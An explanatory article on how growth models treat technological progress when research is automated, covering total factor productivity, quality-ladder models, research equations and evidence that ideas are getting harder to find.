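# Technological progress as a continuous growth rate in economic models of automated research

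## Productivity, growth rates and automated research

Economic growth models represent the state of technology with a single number, usually written A. A higher A means that the same workers and machines produce more. In most of these models, people do the research that raises A. In models of automated research, machines do some or all of it, so research effort grows with technology, computing power or capital as well as with the number of people. Economists and AI researchers use these models to study whether automating research would speed up progress, and by how much.

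Every model of this kind needs a rule for how the level of technology, A, changes. Some models raise A in separate steps, one for each innovation or AI system, and hold it constant in between. In others, A grows continuously, and a "research equation" sets its growth rate based on research effort and the current level of technology. The two approaches give mostly similar results when people do the research, but they can give completely different results when research is automated.

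### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital. A simple production function (a formula that turns inputs into output) shows where it sits:

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponents set the weight of each input, and economists usually take them from the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

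Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, 100 of labour and an output of 200. The combined input is 100, so A is 2. A year later, capital is 104, labour is 101 and output is 206. The combined input is about 101.9, so A is 206 divided by 101.9, or roughly 2.02. Output grew by 3%. Growth in inputs accounts for 1.9 percentage points of that, and higher productivity accounts for the other 1.1.

Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians measure output and inputs, and whatever growth the inputs do not explain goes down as productivity. Economists therefore call it a residual, often the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) divides an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital input. In the bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6%, combined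 inputs by 1.7% and productivity by 0.8%. (Rounding explains the missing tenth.)

The productivity residual is the part of output growth that measured inputs do not explain. Solow used "technical change" for any shift in the production function, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts, while the economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". According to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, the residual isolates shifts in the production function only under competition and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under those conditions, a change in demand should not affect the residual, but in a great many industries it does, apparently because of increasing returns and market power.

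Annual productivity figures also reflect more than changes in technology. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the online economic database FRED, shows productivity growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, and 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. The fall in 2022 does not mean that American firms lost technical knowledge. The estimates are also revised after publication. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its 2024 figure for private business from 1.3% to 1.5% nine months after first releasing it. Published series are therefore imperfect measures of A, the technology term in a growth model, and a year or two of faster measured productivity growth would be weak evidence that research had sped up.

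### The level of technology and its growth rate

The growth rate of technology, g, is the change in A per unit of time divided by A itself:

g = (dA/dt) / A

If A is 2 and rises by 0.02 a year, its growth rate g is 1%. If A is 4 and rises by the same 0.02 a year, g is only 0.5%. A discovery that doubles A overnight makes the economy permanently more productive, but it does not change g unless the model links g to A.

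Discussions of continuous growth tend to conflate three claims: that A grows smoothly, that it grows at a constant rate, and that its growth rate rises. Smooth growth means that A has no jumps. If A doubles overnight every 35 years, it grows at a constant average rate of about 2%, but not smoothly. If it rises steadily by the same amount each year, growth is smooth and the growth rate falls forever. The growth rate can also rise with or without jumps in A.

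Technology has grown at a roughly constant rate since the Industrial Revolution, but the mathematics does not require this. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the growth of labour-augmenting technology in the developed world at about 2% a year over that period. Labour-augmenting technology multiplies only L, so with the weights above, 2% growth in it amounts to 1.4% growth in total factor productivity. They add that steady exponential growth looks like a recent anomaly over longer horizons, since growth clearly accelerated when industrialisation began.

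Whether g rises with A depends on the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent and everything else stays fixed. In the production function above, for example, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.3. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) hold all outside inputs fixed and distinguish cases by whether the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, summed over every route by which A affects its own progress, is below, at or above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling A multiplies dA/dt by only 1.41, so g falls to 71% of its old value. At exactly one, g does not change. At 1.5, doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2.83 and g by 1.41.

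Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. They also warn that the elasticity may not stay constant. Code that is already half as efficient as it could be can at most double in efficiency, whether people or AI systems work on it. So even if the growth rate is rising now, the rise may be temporary.

### Kinds of growth path

The four paths below all start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year. They differ in what happens to the rate afterwards.

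| Path | Rule for dA/dt | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 9.9 years | A after 20 years | g at year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3 | 5% |
| Exponential | 0.1 · A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 10% |
| Doubly exponential | 0.1 · A · (1 + ln A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 595 | 25% |
| Hyperbolic | 0.1 · A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | no value | 100% |

The doubly exponential and hyperbolic paths are both super-exponential, meaning that each eventually overtakes every exponential, because its growth rate rises without limit. A rising growth rate alone does not make a path super-exponential. If g climbs from 10% towards a ceiling of 12%, growth accelerates, but an exponential growing at 13% eventually overtakes it.

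After five years the hyperbolic path is barely ahead of the doubly exponential one, but it has no value from year 10 onwards. Its first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times of infinitely many doublings add up to exactly 10 years. The doublings of the doubly exponential path also get shorter (5.3 years, then 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0), but they shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit, and A on that path is therefore finite at every date.

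An equation has a finite-time singularity when its solution exceeds every finite level before a definite date, as in hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that recent modelling has blurred the distinction between super-exponential growth and a singularity. Economists usually make dA/dt proportional to some power of A. In these models, every power above one produces a singularity, so they exclude doubly exponential growth, which is super-exponential but has no singularity.

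Hardly anyone takes the infinity that a hyperbola predicts literally. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population data and dated its singularity to 13 November 2026. They note that the population was still finite a month before that date. For AI research, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. A hyperbola can still be useful because, as Ord argues, it might describe only a short stretch of time well and still cover an enormous range of A.

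### What "stepwise" can refer to

A stepwise model indexes technology by a whole number and holds productivity, A, constant until that number changes, but modellers use the number to count quite different things.

In quality-ladder models, technology advances through separate innovations, each of which raises a product's quality by some proportion. More research brings the next innovation sooner, and the wait is usually random. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) measures time in innovations, so period t of its "event time" is the arrival of the t-th innovation. On the model's steady path, knowledge grows by the same factor from each period to the next. Converting this into a yearly growth rate requires a separate arrival rate, because ten innovations might take ten years or ten weeks. The size of an innovation is also partly the modeller's choice. Li and colleagues point out that bundling several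 small ideas into one larger idea generally changes the pattern of waiting times as well as the step size.

The unit can also be a generation of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. A generation may contain thousands of innovations, and its length depends on physical factors such as the duration of a training run (currently three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues).

A discrete-time model divides time into periods, typically years or quarters. The modeller chooses their length, and nothing need happen in the world when one ends. Annual productivity statistics divide time in the same way. If shortening the period changes the results a great deal, the modeller has probably built in a delay by accident.

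The share of tasks that machines perform, which some papers call an automation index, is distinct from the technology level A. Trammell and Korinek write it as b, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* uses α. The share runs from 0 to 1, whereas A has no upper limit in the basic models. A laboratory could raise the share from 60% to 80% in a year before A changes at all, and A could double while the share stays constant. The share can also move smoothly or in jumps, so a model may combine continuous technological progress with stepwise automation.

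### Why the choice matters once machines do research

As long as people do the research, modelling technological progress as a continuous growth rate is mostly a matter of convenience. The size of the research workforce follows population and budgets, and it hardly depends on whether last month's improvement is already in use. When research is automated, better technology enlarges the research workforce, which then improves technology further, so the modeller has to specify how long an improvement takes to add to research effort. In an ordinary continuous equation there is no delay, so an improvement made at noon adds to research effort at noon.

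How much this matters depends on the kind of growth. If improvements take effect only at the end of each year, the exponential rule from the table gives an A of 2.59 after ten years, about 5% below the 2.72 on the smooth path. Under the hyperbolic rule, the smooth path reaches infinity in year 10, when the yearly version is at 6.1. The yearly version then grows very fast, passing 10,000 in year 15, but it is finite at every date. Ord proves more generally that if improvements take effect at fixed intervals, no rule for their size can produce a singularity.

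The actual delays vary a lot. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can put improved AI systems to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord considers loops that range from changes to the software around a model to the design of new chips. None is instantaneous, and some could take months or years. A continuous equation seems a fair approximation as long as each round of improvement is short compared with the time A takes to double. On a hyperbolic path, the doubling time approaches zero, so this condition must eventually fail unless the rounds get shorter too.

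### Two quantities that share the letter A

Much recent work on automated AI research uses A for something other than total factor productivity. Cunningham and colleagues define it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. American total factor productivity typically grew by one or two percent a year over the same period.

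Even within AI research, A can mean several things. Chan and colleagues call it "software quality" and would like it to include both efficiency (doing the same tasks with less computing power) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems could not), but they say it is unclear how to weigh the two. Efficiency in running AI systems is the easier case, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. More efficient training yields better researchers instead of more of them, and converting that improvement into an equivalent number of researchers requires an extra assumption, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability and likens efficiency gains to population growth among AI workers. Capability gains raise the limit on research capacity but add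 no workers. Ord therefore suggests that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than the intelligence explosion itself.

The economy-wide meaning also remains in use. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models AI as raising the growth rate of total factor productivity, with an effect that weakens as productivity rises.

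Both groups often write down nearly the same equation, but results from one don't automatically carry over to the other because the feedback loops work differently. In the economy-wide model of Trammell and Korinek, higher productivity raises output, the capital stock grows with output, and the larger capital stock then does the research, so more machines have to be built. With software efficiency, existing chips do more research as soon as the new software is running. Acceleration in software also need not reach the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets increasingly good at improving its own algorithms, while the broader capabilities on which economic output depends do not accelerate.

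## How separate innovations add up to a smooth growth rate

Technology can grow at a continuous rate in a model where it advances only in jumps, provided the jumps are numerous and largely independent. The standard example is the quality-ladder model, which economists developed around 1990 to explain growth as the result of research that firms do for profit.

### The quality ladder

In a quality-ladder model, each product can be improved repeatedly, and each improvement multiplies its quality by the same factor γ. A product that starts with a quality of 1 reaches γ^k after k improvements. With γ = 1.1, three improvements raise quality to about 1.33.

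The improvements arrive at random, following a Poisson process. If researchers work on a product with intensity ι, their probability of reaching the next rung in any short interval dt is ι · dt. If ι is 0.2 per year, they have a chance of about 1 in 1,800 each day, no matter how long they have been trying.

In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), a successful innovation improves all products at once, so output jumps when it arrives. Grossman and Helpman disliked the implication that a single innovator would gain monopoly power across all industries. In their *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989; journal version 1991), each product has its own ladder of quality improvements. Firms race to improve all the products at the same time, and there are so many products that no single one matters to the total. The economy as a whole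 therefore grows smoothly, even though each product's quality rises in jumps.

The products can be consumer goods or inputs into a single final good. If they are inputs, better quality raises total factor productivity in making the final good, so the ladder is a theory of economy-wide A. All inputs have equal weight, and log A is the average of their log qualities.

### Deriving the average growth rate

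Take one sector and let N be the number of innovations it has over t years. Each innovation multiplies productivity by γ, which adds ln γ to its logarithm:

ln A(t) = ln A(0) + N · ln γ

In a Poisson process with a constant arrival rate, the expected value of N is ι · t. The expected rise in ln A is therefore ι · t · ln γ. The growth rate of A is the change in ln A per unit of time, so dividing by t gives the average growth rate:

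g = ι · ln γ

With γ = 1.1 and ι = 0.2 a year, ln γ is 0.0953 and g is 0.0191, or about 1.9% a year.

Grossman and Helpman average logarithms, so the growth rate in their economy is ι · ln γ. Multiplying a 10% improvement by 0.2 instead gives 2.0%, the growth rate of the expected level of A. This is slightly higher because sectors that happen to have many innovations raise the mean. The difference is small for small steps, but when each innovation doubles productivity, ln γ is 0.69 and γ − 1 is 1.

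A single sector's growth averages 1.9% a year but is uneven. In any one year, the sector has an 82% chance of no innovation, which leaves its productivity unchanged, a 16% chance of one, which raises productivity by 10%, and a chance of just under 2% of two or more, which raise it by at least 21%. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the yearly number of innovations has a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.447. Multiplying this by ln γ gives a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points for the sector's yearly growth, more than twice the average.

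### Averaging over many sectors

Now suppose the economy has ten thousand such sectors, equally weighted and independent. The average growth rate is still 1.9%, but the standard deviation falls by a factor of √10,000, or 100, to about 0.04 percentage points. The economy averages around 2,000 innovations a year, with a standard deviation of about 45. Aggregate growth lies between 1.86% and 1.95% in roughly two years out of three.

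Grossman and Helpman's economy has infinitely many products, so the random variation averages out. A fraction ι · dt of the products improves in every short interval dt. Aggregate productivity then follows dA/dt = g · A exactly, although each product improves in jumps.

Averaging growth over more years smooths it just as averaging over more sectors does, but it is a poor substitute because it takes so long. One sector's average growth over T years has a standard deviation of 4.3 divided by √T, so it would take 10,000 years for that average to be as predictable as the average growth of 10,000 sectors in a single year.

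Equal weights and independence both matter a lot. If one sector makes up 20% of the economy, its innovations alone contribute a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and splitting the rest of the economy more finely does not reduce that contribution. Independence is even more fragile. If the yearly growth rates of any two sectors have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation for ten thousand sectors is 0.43 points, ten times the figure for independent ones, and adding more sectors would barely reduce it. A correlation that small seems easy to produce, since a better computer or a new material can speed up progress in many industries at once.

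The same average growth rate is also compatible with very different innovations. All three rows below have a g of 1.9%.

| Step size γ | Innovations per sector per year (ι) | Average wait | Standard deviation of yearly growth, one sector | Standard deviation, 10,000 independent sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.92 | 6 months | 1.4 points | 0.01 points |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 5 years | 4.3 points | 0.04 points |
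| 2 | 0.0275 | 36 years | 11.5 points | 0.11 points |

For one sector, the standard deviation of growth is √(g · ln γ), so larger steps make growth vary more even if its average is the same. With enough independent sectors, these fluctuations become too small to notice, so a modeller who only wants the aggregate path can ignore step size.

### What the growth formula keeps

The formula preserves the average growth rate and its dependence on research. In Grossman and Helpman's model, each unit of research intensity requires a fixed amount of labour, a. Doubling the number of researchers on every product therefore doubles research intensity, ι, which doubles the growth rate, g.

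They also work out how much research firms choose to do. In the basic version of the model, which has one kind of labour, the result is

ι = (1 − 1/γ) · L/a − ρ/γ

L is the labour force, and ρ is the rate at which consumers discount the future. The made-up values γ = 1.1, ρ = 0.02 and L/a = 2.4 give the ι of 0.2 from the example. An L/a of 2.4 means that each product would improve 2.4 times a year if everyone did research. With these values, about 8% of workers are researchers. If the labour force grows by 10%, ι rises to 0.222 and growth permanently rises from 1.9% to 2.1%.

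A larger economy grows faster in the basic model, but Grossman and Helpman show that this depends on who does the research. They add a second kind of labour and a product whose quality never changes. In one case, only skilled workers do research, only unskilled workers make the unchanging product, and the improving products need both kinds of worker in fixed proportions. Having more unskilled workers then slows growth, because it expands the manufacture of the improving products, which draws skilled workers away from research. The value of g depends on how much labour goes into research, and a larger economy does not always put more labour there.

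### What the growth formula leaves out

Most obviously, the smooth growth rate leaves out the variation in waiting times between innovations. An ι of 0.2 implies an average wait of five years, but 18% of waits are shorter than one year and 14% are longer than ten. It also leaves out how sectors diverge in productivity. After 50 years, the average sector has had 10 innovations, with a standard deviation of about 3. A sector with 13 innovations is 77% more productive than one with 7, although both had the same research effort throughout. The aggregate growth rate is constant even though individual products are, as Grossman and Helpman put it, "constantly swapping relative positions".

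The formula also omits how each innovator displaces the previous one. A firm that reaches a new rung takes over the market for that product. Its nearest rivals can still sell the version one rung below, so the leader charges just under γ times the cost of production to give buyers slightly better value. With γ = 1.1, the leader's profit is about 9.1% of sales. The profit ends when another firm reaches the next rung.

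The risk of displacement greatly reduces what an innovation is worth to the firm that makes it. At an interest rate of 2%, a permanent stream of profits would be worth 50 years of profit. If there is also a yearly displacement rate of 0.2, the stream is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 4.5 years. Faster research by other firms therefore reduces the reward for each firm's own research. In equilibrium, ι is at the level where the reward for research just covers its cost.

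Displacement also determines who does the research. If the current leader improved its own product again, its profit would rise from 9.1% of sales to 17.4%, a gain of 8.3 points. An outsider would gain 9.1 points from the same discovery. Competition among outsiders drives the value of an innovation to an outsider down to its cost, so the leader, who gains less, would lose money by trying. In the model, therefore, leaders do no research, and every innovation brings in a new leader. Grossman and Helpman note that this could change if leaders could improve their own products more cheaply than outsiders can.

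Private and social returns to research differ for two reasons. An innovator destroys the profits of the firm it displaces, and that firm bears the loss. The innovator also creates a benefit that it cannot charge for, because all later improvements build on its own. Grossman and Helpman find that firms do too much research when each improvement is very small or very large, and too little when the size is in between.

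These omissions come from keeping only g = ι · ln γ and taking research effort as given, not from smoothness itself. Grossman and Helpman's aggregate economy is perfectly smooth, yet it still includes displacement because they derive ι from firms' decisions. The amount of information lost is clear from a rival model in the same paper, in which research creates additional products and never replaces old ones. After relabelling, the two models have identical equations for research and spending, yet in the rival model firms always do too little research (as long as some research is worth doing at all). Someone who observed only the growth path could not tell which model was right or whether a research subsidy would help.

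This simplification seems acceptable for modeling how fast A grows at a given level of research effort, but it is less acceptable if research effort depends on expected profits. A firm that expects competitors to overtake its next product within months has less reason to fund the research behind it, and a research equation with a fixed effort term does not capture this effect.

### Why the growth is exponential

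Averaging over sectors makes growth smooth, but its exponential form comes from a separate assumption that each innovation raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage.

Suppose instead that each innovation adds a fixed 0.1 to productivity, whatever its current level. If A starts at 1 and ι is 0.2, the economy initially grows by 2% a year. After 50 years, A averages 2 and the growth rate has fallen to 1%. On the original ladder, A would be 2.59 and still growing at 1.9%. Innovations arrive by the same process in both economies, and with enough sectors both paths are equally smooth.

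More generally, let the size of a step be proportional to A^ψ. If all sectors are at the same level, g is proportional to ι · A^(ψ−1), and with ι fixed, ψ is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. The quality ladder sets ψ to one, the borderline between slowing and accelerating growth. This value also has a technical advantage, because the percentage gain from the next step is the same on every rung. With any other value, sectors at different levels grow at different rates, and aggregate growth depends on how spread out those levels are.

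Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, objects that this assumption is a "knife-edge" condition, meaning that the model produces sustained exponential growth only at a single value of a parameter. Almost all theories of growth through research need such a condition, and Horii argues that no concrete evidence from individual technologies supports it. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, goes further and argues from national data that productivity rises by constant amounts.

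Horii's alternative produces a constant growth rate for the economy without exponential improvement in any product. Researchers introduce a constant number of new goods each year, where a "good" is really a group of products that share a technology. Each good starts with a productivity, q, of 1 and then improves according to

dq/dt = c · q^ψ, with ψ below one

A new good's productivity grows at the rate c at first, and this growth slows towards zero as the good ages. Consumers gradually move their spending from old goods to new ones because demand is not very sensitive to price. When an old good gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough to keep their spending on it constant.

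National statisticians do not measure real output by counting units of one unchanging good. They compare the quantities of many goods in adjacent years at a common set of prices, and then chain the yearly growth rates together. In Horii's model, the measured growth rate is therefore the average of all goods' productivity growth rates, weighted by spending. The individual rates are all falling, but new and fast-improving goods keep entering the average. In the long run, the mix of ages is stable and so is the average:

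g = c · (ψ − ε) / (1 − ε)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. In one example, Horii sets c to 0.04, ψ to 0.9 and ε to 0.8, and the formula gives a growth rate of 2% a year. A good improves by 4% a year when new, by 3.3% after 50 years and by 2% after 250 years.

Growth continues in the model for any ψ between ε and one, so it does not depend on an exact value. This makes the model more plausible, although the example is not realistic, because with its numbers half of all spending goes on goods more than 250 years old. Horii also shows that growth can continue with a higher ε if consumers lose interest in old goods quickly enough, or if new goods take over the functions of old ones.

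Horii argues that growth of this kind is more than a statistical artefact, because official figures understate the gains from new goods. They do not capture the full benefit of being able to buy something that did not exist before. Horii measures the gain by how much extra money people would need in an earlier year, at that year's prices and with that year's goods, to be as well off as they are later. In the basic version of the model, this amount grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite after a finite time, since past some point no amount of money spent on old goods can make up for the missing new ones. But the conclusion depends on why people buy new goods. If they do so only because they get bored with the old ones, utility in the model's own units stays flat in the long run while measured output keeps growing.

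In Horii's model, making research more productive also does not raise the long-run growth rate. If research becomes 10% more productive, the number of goods introduced each year is permanently 10% higher, but growth rises only temporarily. Eventually the number of old goods increases in the same proportion, and the average growth rate returns to its earlier level. Horii attributes this result to the simplicity of the basic version, and it would change if more research also made existing goods improve faster. Still, a quality-ladder economy and this one could both grow at a steady 2% and respond quite differently to a large increase in research effort. We therefore cannot infer from a long record of steady aggregate growth how individual technologies improve, or how more research would affect growth.

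### When there are only a few large steps

The averaging argument justifies a smooth growth path for an economy with many sectors, but not for a single technology that improves through a few large generations, each replacing the last. Such a technology is closer to Aghion and Howitt's economy, which has only one quality ladder, so innovations can be averaged only over time.

Suppose that A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, not total factor productivity, and that each new generation of AI systems triples it. Generations arrive at random, one per year on average. The formula gives a g of ln 3, or 1.10 a year, and the smooth path reaches 81 times the starting level after four years. The number of generations in four years has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so it would not be unusual to see two generations, which raise efficiency 9-fold, or six, which raise it 729-fold. If the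 same average growth came from independent improvements of 1% each, there would be about 440 of them in four years, and efficiency would rise 66-fold at one standard deviation below the smooth path and 100-fold at one above.

If a generation arrived exactly once a year, the timing would no longer be random, but efficiency would still rise in steps, staying constant for twelve months and then tripling. A smooth curve drawn through the efficiency levels at each release would overstate efficiency between releases, by a factor of almost three just before the next one.

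A large generation may consist of thousands of small improvements, but whether efficiency grows smoothly depends on when they come into use. If developers add each one to a running system as soon as they find it, efficiency rises in small steps and a continuous growth rate describes it well. If the improvements have to wait for the next training run, they take effect together, and efficiency rises in one large step regardless of how many separate discoveries contributed to it.

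## How the growth rate depends on research

In the quality-ladder model, research effort determines how often innovations arrive, and each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Most models of automated research leave out individual innovations and use a research equation that gives the speed of progress directly. The equation doesn't assume a fixed percentage gain per innovation, so progress can get harder or easier as technology improves.

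### The research equation

The usual form is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is total factor productivity, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. L now stands for research effort, not the whole labour force. Economists measure research effort by counting researchers, or by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. The constant δ converts effort into progress, and its value depends on the units of L and A.

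The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work or because the extra researchers are less able.

The last term, A^(1−β), represents the effect of existing technology on new research. Past discoveries can help by providing better instruments and methods. They can also leave only the difficult problems unsolved. The exponent β measures the net effect on the growth rate, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

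g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, a research team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year, however advanced technology already is. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as A rises. For example, if β is 2, doubling A cuts that percentage to a quarter of what it was.

The growth rate of A can fall even when the amount added to A each year does not. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 − β, so when β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year. When β is between 0 and 1, each further percent of growth takes more research than the last, while each further unit of A takes less. Much of the argument about whether ideas are "getting harder to find" depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in units.

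### Romer, Jones and the research share

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which reduces the equation to g = δL. The growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, as in Grossman and Helpman's quality-ladder model. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, g also grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years.

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones argued that data from industrialised countries contradict this prediction. Research effort had increased enormously during the twentieth century, but growth had not sped up. Jones's solution was to set β above 0. Growth in research effort then offsets rising difficulty, so the economy can grow at a steady rate even though its research workforce keeps expanding.

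Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that exponential growth cannot last in such a model unless the population grows, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. A research subsidy makes the economy permanently richer than it would have been, but it does not permanently raise the growth rate. Many growth theorists disliked this conclusion and looked for another explanation for why growth had not accelerated.

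Some models make growth depend on the share of resources that goes into research. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) describes a larger economy that does more research but also has a greater variety of products to improve, such as more types of contraceptive. Suppose that the number of products is proportional to the population and that a share s of the population does research. The number of researchers per product is then proportional to s. If β is 0 for each product, productivity grows at a rate proportional to s, so doubling the research share permanently doubles the growth rate. Doubling the population has no effect on it.

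Jones objects that the result depends on the number of products growing at exactly the same rate as population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product rises and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls and productivity growth within each product declines toward zero. Growth then comes only from having more products, at a rate proportional to population growth. These models also need β to be exactly 0 within each product, just as Romer's does for the whole economy.

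Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* finds that in almost all of these models, large quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones, so an economy could concentrate its existing researchers on fewer and fewer products, each of which would improve faster than exponentially. If it narrowed the range quickly enough, it could in principle produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time. Even with some practical obstacles, narrowing the range would bring huge gains, which is strange because any country or large firm could have tried it long ago. Young's model avoids this conclusion because putting more researchers on the same product has severely diminishing returns.

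Trammell guesses that rising difficulty accounts for most of the decline in progress per researcher. Other possible causes include red tape and growth in efforts to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Trammell also worries that people who study the effects of advanced AI have relied too heavily on Jones's version, which almost all of their models use. The worry seems reasonable, since the versions can give the same account of the past but different predictions about automation. Still, Jones's version with a variable β is the more useful starting point, because it includes Romer's as a special case and allows the rate at which difficulty rises to be estimated from data.

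### How the growth rate itself changes

Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n. Taking logarithms of the equation for g gives

ln g = ln δ + λ · ln L − β · ln A

Over time, ln L rises at the rate n and ln A rises at the rate g, while δ does not change. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives

(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

The left side is the proportional rate at which the growth rate changes. Growth in research effort raises g, and technological progress lowers it by making further progress harder. The two effects balance when g = λn/β. The growth rate rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above, so it always moves towards the same steady rate.

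Take a λ of 1, a β of 2 and research effort that grows by 2% a year. The steady rate is 1%. Now suppose that the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then goes on growing by 2% a year. The growth rate immediately doubles to 2%, but this is above the steady rate, so it starts to fall. If g₀ is the growth rate just after the doubling and g* is the steady rate, the exact path is

g(t) = g* / [1 − (1 − g*/g₀) · e^(−λnt)]

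The table sets A to 1 at the time of the doubling.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate | A compared with no doubling | dA/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | equal | 0.020 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 15% higher | 0.021 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 28% higher | 0.026 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 37% higher | 0.040 |

The growth rate takes about 20 years to fall halfway back, and after a century it is still slightly above 1%. A temporary effect can therefore last longer than a working life and could easily be mistaken for a permanent one in a few decades of data. The return is slower if research effort grows more slowly, because the exponential term shrinks at the rate λn.

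The doubling does have a permanent effect on the level of technology. In the long run, A ends up 2^(λ/β), or 1.41, times as high as it would otherwise have been. The exponent is the returns ratio, r, which is 0.5 here. With human researchers, r tells us how much a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises A, in percent. (It becomes much more important when machines do the research, because it then helps to decide whether growth accelerates.)

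A sudden discovery, unlike an increase in research effort, lowers the growth rate. If A jumps by 10% in the same economy, the growth rate falls from 1% to 0.83%, because the economy has reached a more difficult stage of research early. Fifty years later, A is only 3.8% above its old path, and the lead eventually disappears. In Romer's model, by contrast, A would stay 10% ahead forever.

If research effort stops growing altogether, the steady rate is zero. The growth rate then follows

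g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

With a β of 2, growth that starts at 1% falls to 0.5% after 50 years and to 0.33% after 100. Technology still improves without limit, but more and more slowly in percentage terms.

All of this takes n as given from outside the model, which would not be reasonable if machines did the research.

### Evidence that progress is getting harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If λ is 1, this equals δ · A^(−β), so a fall in research productivity as A rises is direct evidence that β is positive. They find large falls for the American economy as a whole and for individual industries, products and firms.

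The most famous example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The doubling time stayed at roughly two years, but keeping up this pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of highly educated men. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that this measure grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or roughly thirtyfold in total, while total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year. If Romer's equation were right, growth that started at 2% in 1948 would have been above 50% by 2014.

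On a steady path, λn equals βg, so r equals g/n. With g at 1.41 and n at 5.15, r is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues, using a λ of 1, calculate a β of about 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. On either estimate, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.3%.

Moore's law gives a very different β, even though the increase in research effort was of a similar order. Research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or 7% a year, while transistor density grew by about 35% a year, so with a λ of 1, β is only around 0.2. Density doubled about twenty times over that period, so a modest increase in difficulty per doubling added up to a large one. We can therefore infer little about β from the number of extra researchers needed to keep growth constant unless we also know how much the technology improved.

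These calculations assume a steady path, but Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that rising education and research intensity have kept the United States far from one. Neither can rise forever. If r is 0.3 and research effort eventually grows by only 1% a year, total factor productivity will grow by 0.3% a year in the long run, much less than its postwar average.

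### Replies to Bloom and colleagues

Erdil and colleagues object that the national data contain little evidence that research affects productivity. They add random shocks to the research equation and estimate its parameters from the same data. This gives a β of 5.42, with a standard error of about 2.5, and a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. The implied r of 0.245 is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure, but the data do not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect.

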